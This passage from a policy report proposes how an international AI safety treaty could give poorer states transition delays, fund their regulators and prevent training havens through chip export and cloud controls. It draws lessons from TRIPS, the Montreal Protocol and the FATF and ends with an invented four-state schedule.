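Implementation has also progressed fairly well. The WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026) reports that the share of commitments notified as implemented had reached 89.6 per cent by 4 December 2026, up from 71.6 per cent at the end of 2021. Among LDCs, the share rose from 34.2 to 72.3 per cent. These figures rely on governments' own notifications, and they do not measure punctuality, since a commitment that a country postponed and then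 met counts the same as one it met on the original date.

Requests for more time give a rough idea of how often countries run late. Countries had made 364 by February 2026, about three quarters of them for Category C duties, according to Aduana News' *2026 Review of the Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026). Another 159 measures were implemented ahead of schedule, by 23 members. Countries also implemented 41 Category C measures with their own money, which suggests that some had asked for help they could do without, or gave up waiting for it.

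Much of the difficult work remains. About a third of all Category C measures are due between 2026 and 2030, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Members Advance Review of Trade Facilitation Agreement Implementation*. The WTO's *Trade Facilitation Committee advances TFA review and discusses implementation support* (2026) reports that several groups of developing countries are worried about the future of the fund that helps them find assistance.

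A country that reforms its customs gets much of the benefit itself. One integrated border post, for example, cut crossing times from 72 hours to 30 minutes. But a government that trains AI inspectors mostly protects people in other countries, so it has less reason to choose an early compliance date and keep to it.

An AI agreement could therefore copy the sorting, but only for tasks that can safely wait, such as states setting up their own licensing authority or finding small clusters. Every date would have to fall within the maximum delay for that task. States would also need to decide faster than under the customs agreement, which gave LDCs until August 2022, five and a half years after it took effect, to set their final Category C dates. Six months would suit AI better, with the AI agreement's staff helping to write the assessment on a standard form and a common fund paying for it.

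A Category C duty waits until the country has the capacity to comply. Copying this rule in an AI agreement would be dangerous, because a donor could extend another state's exemption by not paying, and a government could extend its own by turning down help. The agreement should instead keep the fixed date and use the outside body proposed earlier for states that are not ready. A donor that has failed to deliver promised help should pay that body's costs, so that it saves nothing by delaying.

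### What an AI regulator needs

Some tasks have to stay with the host government, because only its officials can order a company to stop, cut off its electricity, search a building against the owner's will or prosecute someone. Even the poorest state therefore needs a small office with legal powers, a secure line to other parties and somebody on call at night. Ten people could probably run this office in a country with few chips.

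To judge a frontier model, an authority needs evaluators who understand machine learning, and specialists in subjects such as biology and computer security who can tell whether a model's answer is dangerous. It needs access to the model before release, preferably to a version without the usual refusals, because otherwise it may only be testing the safety filter. It also needs enough computing power to run thousands of trials, and secure premises to prevent theft of the model or the test questions.

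Governments have given their AI safety institutes very different amounts. Britain started its institute in 2023 with £100 million, and it has grown to more than 100 technical staff. In 2024 Canada set aside C$50 million over five years, and the US Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for the year. These were opening budgets for bodies that mainly do research and test models with the developers' consent, and that did not have to license anyone or search for chips.

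A rough budget for a full authority, with invented salaries and prices, might look like this:

- 60 staff at an average cost of $150,000: $9 million
- 200 H100 chips, rented all year at $2.50 an hour each: $4.4 million
- secure premises and computer systems: $3 million
- travel, translation and outside experts: $3.6 million

The total is $20 million a year, the same figure used earlier for a licensing office and ten times the budget of Uganda's whole TRIPS programme. The 200 chips would also put a small country over the 100-chip threshold suggested earlier, so equipping its own safety regulator could end its exemption. The authority should rent its computing in a monitored data centre, at home or abroad.

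A country that hosts a large data centre can afford such an authority. If 50,000 chips rent for $2.50 an hour around the clock, they bring in about $1.1 billion a year, and a 2 per cent levy would raise $22 million. The agreement's fund should collect the levy and pass it on, because a regulator that depends directly on one company's revenue may hesitate to shut that company down.

### Building, sharing or borrowing

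It makes little sense for every state to build a full authority. The table compares four arrangements for the 43 LDCs, again with invented figures. The assumptions are that a ten-person office costs $1 million a year, that five regional bodies would be enough, at $40 million each, and that each country needs 30 weeks of an inspector's time a year at $10,000 a week.

| Arrangement | Cost per year for all 43 | Main cost in sovereignty |
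|---|---|---|
| A full authority in every state | $860 million | Little, if the state can pay for it without donors |
| Five regional bodies and 43 small offices | $243 million | Neighbours share decisions and probably a common law |
| Borrowed inspectors and 43 small offices | $56 million | Foreigners enter sensitive sites and may report to their own governments |
| Recognition of other states' tests and 43 small offices | $43 million | The state relies on a judgement it cannot fully check |

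The shortage of people is more serious than the cost. Full authorities in every LDC would need 2,580 staff, many of them with skills that AI companies pay very well for. Borrowing inspectors would require the equivalent of about 30 full-time staff. This comparison somewhat understates the staff needed for borrowing, since a country with a large data centre would need far more than 30 weeks of inspection a year.

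One existing regional body, the African Intellectual Property Organisation (OAPI), grants patents for its members, so none of them needs a full patent office. But their shared law also made most of them comply with TRIPS years earlier than they had to. A regional AI body could have the opposite problem if the member with the largest data centre persuaded its neighbours to keep the common rules weak. The body would be safer if it supplied evaluators and advice and left each member free to adopt stricter rules.

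Inspectors borrowed from another state are easier to accept when the arrangement is mutual. Since the early 1990s, Brazil and Argentina have run a joint nuclear agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. A state without data centres has no comparable sites to open to inspection, but its officials could join inspection teams in richer countries. They would learn the work, and the inspections would look less like strong states supervising weak ones.

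Inspectors' loyalties would still be a problem. An engineer on loan from the United States or China could learn which customers use a data centre and how well it is guarded. The host should be able to reject individual inspectors, but only a limited number of times, so that it can't reject everyone. Using teams of mixed nationality, employed by the agreement's technical body during the visit, would also help.

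Recognising another state's tests is the cheapest arrangement and the quickest to set up. Many medicines regulators in poorer countries already speed up approvals by relying on World Health Organization assessments, though they still make the final decision themselves. But a mistake by the original tester then affects every country that relied on its results. Aviation authorities around the world had accepted the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The second crash happened in Ethiopia, an LDC. Ethiopia grounded its airline's remaining 737 MAX aircraft before the American regulator acted, and it sent the flight recorders to France for analysis because it could not read them itself.

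Ethiopia used an outside laboratory but kept its power to decide. An AI agreement could likewise give every state the right to choose among several recognised laboratories and to suspend a model on its territory while it seeks a second opinion. The right to suspend would allow only stricter action, so a state could not use a favourable opinion from one laboratory to release a model that another had found dangerous.

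For most LDCs, the best starting point is a small national office that relies on recognised tests and borrowed inspectors. On the figures above, these offices would cost about $56 million a year for all 43 LDCs combined. Regional bodies could follow once enough local people have been trained to staff them. A state that attracts a large data centre should use the revenue to start building a full authority.

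### The channels that already exist

Several organisations could provide parts of this. The United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and its members have tested models together. Kenya was the only African country among the founding members, and none was a least developed country (LDC). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, describes the network as a channel for joint testing of frontier models. This joint testing makes the network the most suitable existing source of recognised tests, although its members have no duty to accept one another's results or to help non-members.

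The same publication lists the UN's efforts. The General Assembly has passed a resolution on building AI capacity, and the Secretary-General has reported on ways to fund it through voluntary contributions. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has a method for assessing how ready a country is to apply the agency's recommendation on AI ethics. These efforts reach many more poor countries than the network does, but they deal mainly with access to AI and ethical rules. A country could do well in UNESCO's assessment and still have nobody who can check what is running in a data centre.

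The voluntary funding and the number of possible donors are both concerns after the experience with Article 67 of TRIPS. A lagging state could ask for help from Britain's institute, the network, several UN agencies and China's new AI organisation, each with its own forms and conditions. Under TRIPS, donors worried about duplicating one another's work, and many did nothing. The AI agreement's secretariat should keep one public list of what each state needs, who has promised it and by what date. The list would show which tasks nobody had taken on, and states could still accept help from rivals, as several already do.

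### Whether help with testing spreads dangerous capability

Helping a state test models is less risky than giving it chips, but it still has risks. To find out whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen, evaluators write difficult questions and record what a correct answer contains. A complete set of these questions and answers would be useful to a terrorist, as would a copy of the model with its refusals removed. Evaluators also learn skills that an AI company would pay for, because they know how to get the best performance out of a model, for example by giving it better tools or letting it try a task many times. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them.

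However, most of what lagging states need first involves little dangerous knowledge. Courses on counting chips, reading a data centre's logs or drafting a licensing law do not teach anyone to build a weapon. People who want a dangerous model also have easier sources than a training programme for regulators, since the best downloadable models are only about half a year behind the leading ones in cyber abilities. This argument would be weaker if the agreement succeeded in keeping powerful models private, because evaluators' copies and methods would then be among the few things left to steal.

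The parties can restrict each kind of help according to how useful it would be to someone who stole it. They can publish training materials on inspection, incident reports and basic testing. Methods for getting the best performance out of a model should go only to vetted staff, who would work on less capable models at first. Dangerous question sets and models that do not refuse requests should stay in a few well-guarded laboratories, where visiting evaluators can use them but cannot take copies home.

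Under this arrangement, poor states would have to trust results from laboratories in richer ones, and some will suspect that the results favour companies from the laboratory's own country. Having laboratories in two rival countries test each model would help, because an American and a Chinese laboratory are unlikely to agree on a false result that benefits only one of them. If the two disagree, the developer should have to wait to release the model until a third laboratory has tested it. Lagging states can also contribute test questions. In one of the network's joint exercises, members tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, in which evaluators in London or San Francisco could easily miss a dangerous answer.

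## Preventing havens

An agreement that postpones only the duties that can safely wait exempts no party from the limits on training. A haven could still arise in a member state that cannot yet enforce those limits, in one whose small, unregistered clusters have become powerful enough to matter, or in a state that never joined. The risk depends on whether companies move work to places with weaker rules and whether other governments can stop them.

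### The medicines industries that grew under exemptions

India stopped granting patents on medicines in 1972. By the economist Sudip Chaudhuri's estimates, foreign companies held about 68 per cent of the Indian market in 1970 and 23 per cent in 2004, the last year before India had to grant such patents again. Indian companies developed new ways to make foreign drugs and sold the copies abroad. In 2001 the manufacturer Cipla offered a three-drug HIV treatment for $350 per patient a year, when the patented versions cost $10,000 or more. Later in the decade Indian companies supplied over 80 per cent of the HIV medicines that donors bought for developing countries.

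Bangladesh's drug industry is smaller than India's and started differently. Eight foreign companies made roughly three quarters of the country's medicines until 1982, when the government restricted what they could sell. Local manufacturers now supply about 98 per cent of the medicines the country uses, including copies of drugs still under patent elsewhere. They import most of their active ingredients and export about $200 million worth of medicines a year, less than a hundredth of what India exports.

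The TRIPS delay for least developed countries (LDCs) was partly meant to allow this kind of growth. In a safety agreement, the equivalent would be a country using its delay to become a centre for unlicensed training, which would defeat the agreement's purpose.

The patent exemption was never enough by itself. India had state-owned drug factories, public laboratories and a huge home market before 1972. Most LDCs had the same legal freedom as Bangladesh but produced very little, because they lacked chemists, capital and enough paying customers. Uganda is a partial exception. Cipla helped set up a factory there that opened in 2007, two years after India began granting patents on medicines. Uganda did not have to grant them, but its government had also promised to buy the factory's products, so the exemption was only one attraction.

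Drafters can't assume that poverty will keep frontier AI out of most lagging states too, because an AI company can rent chips in one country and operate them from another, whereas a drug company needs technicians where its factory is.

### What a developer would need abroad

| Need | Can a lagging state offer it? | Who else could withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Only by importing them | Chip makers and exporting governments |
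| Electricity and land | Often | Usually nobody outside the country |
| Skilled staff | Rarely, but engineers can work remotely | The engineers' home governments |
| Customers | Rarely, but a developer can sell the finished model elsewhere | Governments of the countries where the customers live |
| Tolerant law | Yes, through a delay or weak enforcement | Nobody directly, though other parties can press the host to change it |

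American export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, so they rent its chips in other countries. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asia. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, adds that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, and that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000. All of this was legal at the time. Many Chinese customers had reserved their capacity for five to seven years.

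Tan considers 2,300 chips far too few to train a new frontier model, but they are enough to matter to a regulator. If they ran at half speed, as assumed earlier for H100s, together they would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about three weeks.

The business became large enough to affect national economies. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) estimates that 32 per cent of working data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, and that the share could reach 63 per cent if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that capacity rented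 abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's computing power in 2026.

The United States acted against these rentals in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. The first effects appeared within days. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI, another developer, might have to delay its next flagship model until 2027, although American companies' efforts to stop others from training on their models' answers had already slowed it. Asian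 data centres, meanwhile, started looking for American customers, according to the head of Liquid Compute, which tracks rental prices, quoted in Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026).

The Chinese developers went abroad to get chips rather than to avoid a safety law. Their case therefore shows that training abroad is practical on a large scale, but it is weak evidence of how many companies would do it to avoid a licence. A company whose training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars is unlikely to go abroad to save a few million on paperwork, but it might if it were refused a licence. The case also suggests that a haven built on imported chips is fragile, because the supplier's government can make it much less useful at short notice.

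### Duties that follow the developer

Each party could apply its licensing law to its own companies wherever they train. A developer based in California would then need the same approval for a training run in Johor as for one in Texas. This would reduce one term in the earlier formula for expected harm, the number of runs that would relocate because of a delay, without restricting the lagging state's own developers.

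American chip controls already work partly in this way. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to subsidiaries of companies based in China, Macau and certain other places, even when the subsidiary is elsewhere. After the withdrawal of a later rule left this requirement in some doubt, the government confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied.

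Home governments might not enforce this safeguard. A convention signed in 1997 by members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires governments to prosecute their companies for bribing foreign officials. In 2022, the campaign group Transparency International judged that only two of the 47 exporting countries it assessed, the United States and Switzerland, were actively enforcing such rules. Governments have little reason to punish a national company for something that helps it win business abroad. They may be stricter about AI, since a dangerous model trained abroad can harm people at home, but they may also want their own developer to stay ahead.

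A company can also change its nationality. Manus, which makes AI agents and has Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. The duty should therefore apply to the developer, its ultimate parent and the owner of the chips it uses. A start-up registered in an exempt state might have no parent within any party's jurisdiction, but the 10,000 chips it rents usually belong to a data centre company or a bank that does business in many countries. The chip owner would have to see a valid licence before letting a covered run begin.

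Several governments could then claim authority over the same run. One licence should be enough, provided it comes from an authority the parties have recognised. If a licence from any government were enough, developers would look for the most permissive one with any connection to the project.

### Conditions on chips and cloud services

Since nearly every lagging state imports its chips, exporters can attach conditions to them. The November rule is the most developed example. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips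 sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, which the American government considers likely places for diversion, unless the buyer has an American headquarters or parent.

The rule defines "significant" by total processing performance, a measure of how fast chips calculate, and sets the limit at 12 million. The treaty draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies scores one Nvidia H100 at 15,840, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a cluster. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator cannot buy chips for a local bank and then rent them to a Chinese developer.

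A safety agreement could use much of this design, but it would need to close some gaps.

The American rule sorts customers by nationality, because its purpose is to preserve a lead over China. An American developer could still avoid a future licensing law at home by renting a large cluster in Malaysia. Safety conditions therefore have to apply to every customer, including American and Chinese ones.

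The limit also covers only the size of the cluster, not how long a customer uses it. On the assumptions used earlier, 750 H100s would stay under the limit and could still complete a run of 10^25 operations in about five months. A safety agreement should count each customer's use over time, which data centre operators can do from their billing records without looking at anybody's data. At full speed in low-precision arithmetic, 10^25 operations take at least 1.4 million H100-hours, which would cost $3.5 million at $2.50 an hour. A customer that has rented fewer H100-hours than that across all providers cannot have reached the threshold. Providers would have to report customers as they approached it, and inspectors could ignore nearly everyone else.

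Existing contracts are a further problem. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That transition is short by the standards of trade law but long for AI. The 15,000 Blackwell chips in Tencent's Japanese deal, running at half their top speed, could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, 26 times the EU's threshold. The threat of restrictions is also a weak deterrent for an operator that already has all the chips it needs for its next training run.

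Customers are hard to identify. Tan notes that developers can hide behind shell companies and spread their work over several clusters, and that the American export bureau already struggles to check physical shipments. Providers would have to do most of the vetting. The conditions that the US government set in January 2026 for certain chip sales to China itself are a partial model. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment (Federal Register, 2026). Total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of its sales for use in the United States.

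Enforcement depends on the exporting country's politics. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export bureau. The department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November. The next day, Malaysia advised its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The host government acted within a day of the blacklisting, but the exporter had taken months to get that far. An agreement's technical body should be able to blacklist a company itself, so that one government's ties to a chip maker cannot delay the decision.

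### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a government's oversight of AI met agreed standards. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. The organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading with a haven would risk losing its own certification.

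The proposed import ban is probably too broad. Almost any product may soon involve AI at some stage, and customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a shirt which model scheduled the factory's shifts. A ban on models and AI services from uncertified countries would be easier to apply. It would also deprive developers in those countries of customers they need to recover the cost of a training run.

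A certifier also needs a standard, and governments do not yet share one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that governments address much the same subjects in very different ways. Of the twenty jurisdictions, only the European Union and South Korea decide which models to regulate by applying a numerical threshold to a property of the model itself. The agreement would have to set a common standard before a certifier could apply it.

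The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how certification might work. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its recommendations. Assessors from other countries visit a state and examine both its laws and their results. A state with serious weaknesses goes on a "grey list" and agrees to a plan with deadlines for fixing them. The FATF also keeps a "black list", which in 2025 included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and asks its members to take countermeasures against the worst cases on it.

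The FATF cannot impose fines, but its lists work because banks treat customers in listed countries as risky. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country joins the grey list. Governments therefore work hard to get off it. The United Arab Emirates did so in just under two years, and Pakistan took more than four.

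The lists' effect on money laundering is less certain, because nobody can measure laundering well. The lists have also hurt people they were not aimed at, because some banks stopped serving poor countries altogether instead of checking each customer. An AI list could have the same effect if cloud companies cut off a listed country's hospitals along with its data centres. The penalties should therefore cover large chip orders and large training runs, but not ordinary access to finished models.

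The FATF changed its criteria in October 2024 to concentrate on countries with high incomes or large financial sectors. It now reviews an LDC for listing only if the country poses a significant risk, and gives it two years to improve first. This differentiates countries by their amount of risky activity, much like the computing power thresholds discussed earlier. An AI certifier would likewise have to treat a state as compliant while it used a permitted delay and met its interim duties, such as registering large clusters and training runs. Otherwise the certifier would penalise the states the agreement had promised more time.

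Two years is far too long to wait if a state has 50,000 unsupervised chips. Certification is better suited to slow problems such as an underfunded regulator. Chip deliveries should stop at once if a state refuses an inspection or hides a cluster, whether or not it is certified.

*Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes an earlier American rule, from January 2025, that would have given access to large clusters of advanced chips to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures. The next administration decided not to enforce it, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it, including its export controls on model weights. Governments that had started to adapt to the 2025 rule gained little from doing so. A treaty would be a more reliable basis for such an offer than one country's regulations.

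### Refusing to supply states outside the agreement

A non-party measure restricts trade or technology going to states that have not joined an agreement. The draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies contains a severe one, under which only parties could own or operate AI chips, or the means to make them, where unsupervised use could lead to superintelligence. Parties would also have to support, or at least not obstruct, each other's reasonable efforts to stop work towards superintelligence in outside states. If export controls and sanctions did not stop such work, Scher and colleagues would let coalition members disrupt it in other ways, which they compare to past interventions against weapons programmes.

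The ban on supply makes joining much more attractive for a state that wants a large data centre, and it removes the advantage a country might otherwise gain by staying out. It does not affect chips a state already has. Weak customs services in member states could also undermine the ban, since a dealer could import chips legally into a lagging member and resell them across the border. A member should therefore have to show where its earlier purchases are before it can buy more chips.

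The more forceful measures are harder to defend. A state with no wish to build superintelligence might still refuse to join because it distrusts the two powers that run the agreement. If it lets inspectors in and obeys the limits anyway, other states have no safety reason to deny it chips. The ozone treaty made an exception for non-members that complied with its limits.

### The Montreal Protocol

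The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that an agreement can give poorer countries a long delay and still control the harm. It restricts substances that damage the ozone layer, at first mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans.

Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries could delay each control by ten years, but only while they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year. Americans used more than a kilogram each at the time. A country above the cap had to follow the rich countries' timetable, however poor it was. Eligibility for the delay therefore depended on how much of the exempt activity a country carried out, a condition that TRIPS did not include.

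The cap was still generous to large countries because it was set per person. China had about 1.1 billion people, so it could have kept its delay while using some 330,000 tonnes a year, slightly more than the United States used in 1986. An AI agreement should avoid this mistake by setting its limit for the country as a whole rather than per person. A per-person limit of one H100 for every 100,000 people would allow Fiji nine chips without supervision and India more than 14,000.

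China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first, partly because nobody had promised to pay for switching to other chemicals. In 1990 the parties agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. Seven rich and seven developing countries sit on its executive committee, so neither group can outvote the other. TRIPS had no comparable fund, and the help promised under it produced much less.

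The delay also included intermediate steps. Rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999 at the average level of 1995 to 1997, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 per cent by 2007 and end it by 2010. Other parties could therefore see by 1999, eleven years before the final date, whether a country was on course.

In 1990, parties to the Montreal Protocol stopped importing CFCs from states that had not joined, and in 1993 they stopped exporting CFCs to them. They also banned imports from those states of refrigerators, air conditioners and other products that contained CFCs. A non-member could keep trading if a meeting of the parties found that it was following the controls. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, is the usual example of a country that joined largely because of these bans. Taiwan could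 not join because the UN does not recognise it as a state, but it followed the controls anyway to protect its exports. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol.

The exempt activity grew during the delay, as it had under TRIPS. India legally produced an average of about 22,600 tonnes of CFCs a year from 1995 to 1997, more than three times what it used itself, and exported much of the surplus to other developing countries.

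The Montreal Protocol did not at first have adequate controls against smuggling. After rich countries ended production of CFCs, people there who owned old cars and cooling systems would pay high prices for CFCs that were still cheap elsewhere. Estimates put the illegal trade in the mid-1990s at about 20,000 tonnes a year, and customs officials in Miami ranked CFCs second only to drugs in value among smuggled goods. Much of the supply came from Russia, which had missed its own deadline, and some came from China and India. The parties did not agree that every country had to license its imports and exports until 1997, ten years after signing the protocol. An AI agreement should have a similar licensing system for chips in place before the first transition period begins.

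Cheating continued on a smaller scale even after the final deadline. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned substance, had been rising since about 2012. In 2019, Rigby and colleagues traced around half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the government acted against illegal producers. Scientists found the breach because the gas stays in the air for decades and anyone can measure it. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace once it is over, though its electricity use may reveal it while it is running.

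The Montreal Protocol survived violations because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount released. The parties have eliminated around 98 per cent of the controlled substances, so a few thousand illegal tonnes slow the recovery without preventing it. An AI agreement that stopped 98 per cent of dangerous training runs might still fail. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, often at a good profit. A state that gives up frontier training has only a partial substitute in supervised computing time.

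The combination of a cap, a fund and trade bans is still worth copying, because each made the others easier to accept. Developing countries might well have resisted the trade bans without the fund, and rich countries would have had less reason to pay for a delay without a cap.

### A cartel of suppliers

Lagging states could object that these safeguards let a few rich countries decide who may have advanced technology. The history of nuclear export controls supports this objection. After India's nuclear test in 1974, exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. In 2008 its members exempted India from a central rule, although India still had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States wanted closer relations with India, and smaller countries could reasonably conclude that the rules depended on which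 country wanted an exemption.

Chip controls raise the same suspicion. The November rule exempts buyers headquartered in America from the new licences for the five countries, and it pushes Asian data centres to seek American customers. The Business Times reports that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and 24 November, to $7.19. Other factors, such as the fall in AI shares, may have contributed, but cheaper rentals benefit American developers.

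Only a handful of countries can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. An agreement can limit how they use this power but cannot remove it. The conditions for buying chips should be public and the same for every customer. Each decision should have a deadline, and buyers should be able to appeal to a body on which lagging states have half the seats. Suppliers that refuse a buyer that meets the conditions should owe it compensation. If the United States and China will not accept these terms for their own companies, lagging states will be right to call the arrangement a cartel.

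### Driving states towards a rival bloc

Tan warns that strict checks on customers could lead data centres outside the United States to choose Chinese chips instead. China could also retaliate. When the United States widened its export controls in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China makes 93 per cent of the world's rare-earth magnets. Garcia Herrero notes that the truce suspending these measures ends on 10 January 2027.

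For now, China has few chips to offer. According to Garcia Herrero, two leading Chinese chips perform 55 to 75 per cent below the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, and Tan describes a severe shortage of chips for export. A state that left the American supply chain today would wait a long time for a large cluster. This could change within a typical transition period. Rhodium Group estimates that, under strict American controls, the United States would have 17 times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only five times as much if it grows quickly.

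The objection is therefore strong if China has not joined the agreement. Members could deny chips to a haven for a few years, but would then have to compete with a Chinese supplier that imposed fewer conditions. The objection is much weaker if China is a party and applies the same conditions, so Chinese participation matters more for preventing havens than that of any number of lagging states. The conditions should also depend on activity rather than nationality, because China will not enforce a rule written to hold back its own companies.

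### Open models and cheaper training

Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can run it on whatever chips they have, and controls on large clusters do not cover that use. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure already helps Chinese models spread. A haven would need to host only one successful training run. Even if it then lost all its chips, the published model would remain just as available. Safeguards against havens therefore have to work before training begins. Banning imports of the model later would punish the developer but would not stop determined users from downloading it.

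The safeguards weaken more gradually as training requires less computation. Chan told a US House committee in written testimony that a shortage of computing power has led China's AI industry to concentrate on efficiency. Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4 model, built on one with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. Z.AI is describing its own product, but the claim fits the general trend. If the computation needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds a year, within two years the 760 H100s that the American rule allows would achieve what takes about 6,800 today.

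Frontier developers will also use the better methods, so a haven with few chips would usually remain behind them. It could still be dangerous if all it needs is a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, because a small cluster can eventually produce a model with that ability. Lowering the limits each year, as suggested earlier, would help only until they covered too many ordinary computers for any exporter to enforce them.

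Developers can slow this by protecting their models. Training on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, is one of the cheapest ways to catch up. Sources told The Business Times that efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic to block it have slowed Chinese developers. An agreement could require every frontier developer to watch for customers who collect answers on the scale needed for distillation and report them to the technical body. A company in a haven would then have to do more of the work with its own chips, which inspectors and exporters have a better chance of finding.

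## A worked schedule for four invented states

A drafter can test the choices made so far by writing them into one schedule and working through it on paper. The four states below, their figures and the events that affect them are all invented. The states' initials stand for poor, middle-income, rich and ambitious. The table counts chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power.

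| Invented figures | Pelu | Mardia | Rovia | Alvania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 20 million | 30 million | 8 million | 90 million |
| Income per person | $1,000 | $8,000 | $50,000 | $11,000 |
| Chips (H100 equivalents) | 40 | 60,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Owners of the chips | A university and a telephone company | One foreign company | Local and foreign companies | Mostly two local developers |
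| Resident developers of large models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Staff regulating AI | 4 | 25 | 30 | 120 |

The four states' chip counts are realistic. The World Bank's *Compute* puts low-income countries' share of the world's co-location capacity (data centre space rented to other companies) below 0.1 per cent in June 2025, so Pelu's handful of chips is typical. Mardia's cluster is small compared with a real one in the Malaysian state of Johor, which grew from 34,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 584,000 in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*. Rovia is modelled on Abu Dhabi, where Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects 253,000 H100 equivalents in December 2026 and about two million by January 2028. Alvania has roughly as many as OpenAI alone had in 2024, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates at 386,000. OpenAI had 1.7 million a year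 later.

Mardia is in a weaker position than its 60,000 chips suggest. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish hosting an activity from being home to the company behind it, and point out that neither establishes government control. The Johor site's operator, DayOne, has its headquarters abroad, in Singapore, and Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips. An official in Mardia could therefore know every building on the site without knowing whom to order to stop a training run.

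### The draft schedule

Under the draft, developers need a licence to train above 10^25 operations, and nobody may train above 10^27. All delays run from the same starting date. Only a state with fewer than 100 H100 equivalents in total may delay recording its small clusters, so only Pelu qualifies. Whether a state may delay setting up its own institutions depends on an outside assessment of its regulator. All four states get some extra time to set them up, but Pelu receives outside help free while the others pay.

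| Duty | Applies on the first day | Delayed | Interim duty | Help owed | What ends the delay | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training limits | No run above 10^27 operations | Nothing | None | Supervised computing time from month 1 | No delay | Pause order within hours; chip deliveries stop |
| Licensing | No run above 10^25 without a recognised licence | The state's own licensing office | An outside body answers each application within 30 days | Trainers, and money for staff by month 24 | Month 48, or the opening of a large data centre if sooner | Pause order; the chips' owner cannot buy more |
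| Chip records | Clusters above 100 H100s; all imports | Existing clusters of 16 to 100 | No growth without notice | Two visiting inspectors | Month 24, or a building permit that takes the state over its limit | Deliveries stop until the records match |
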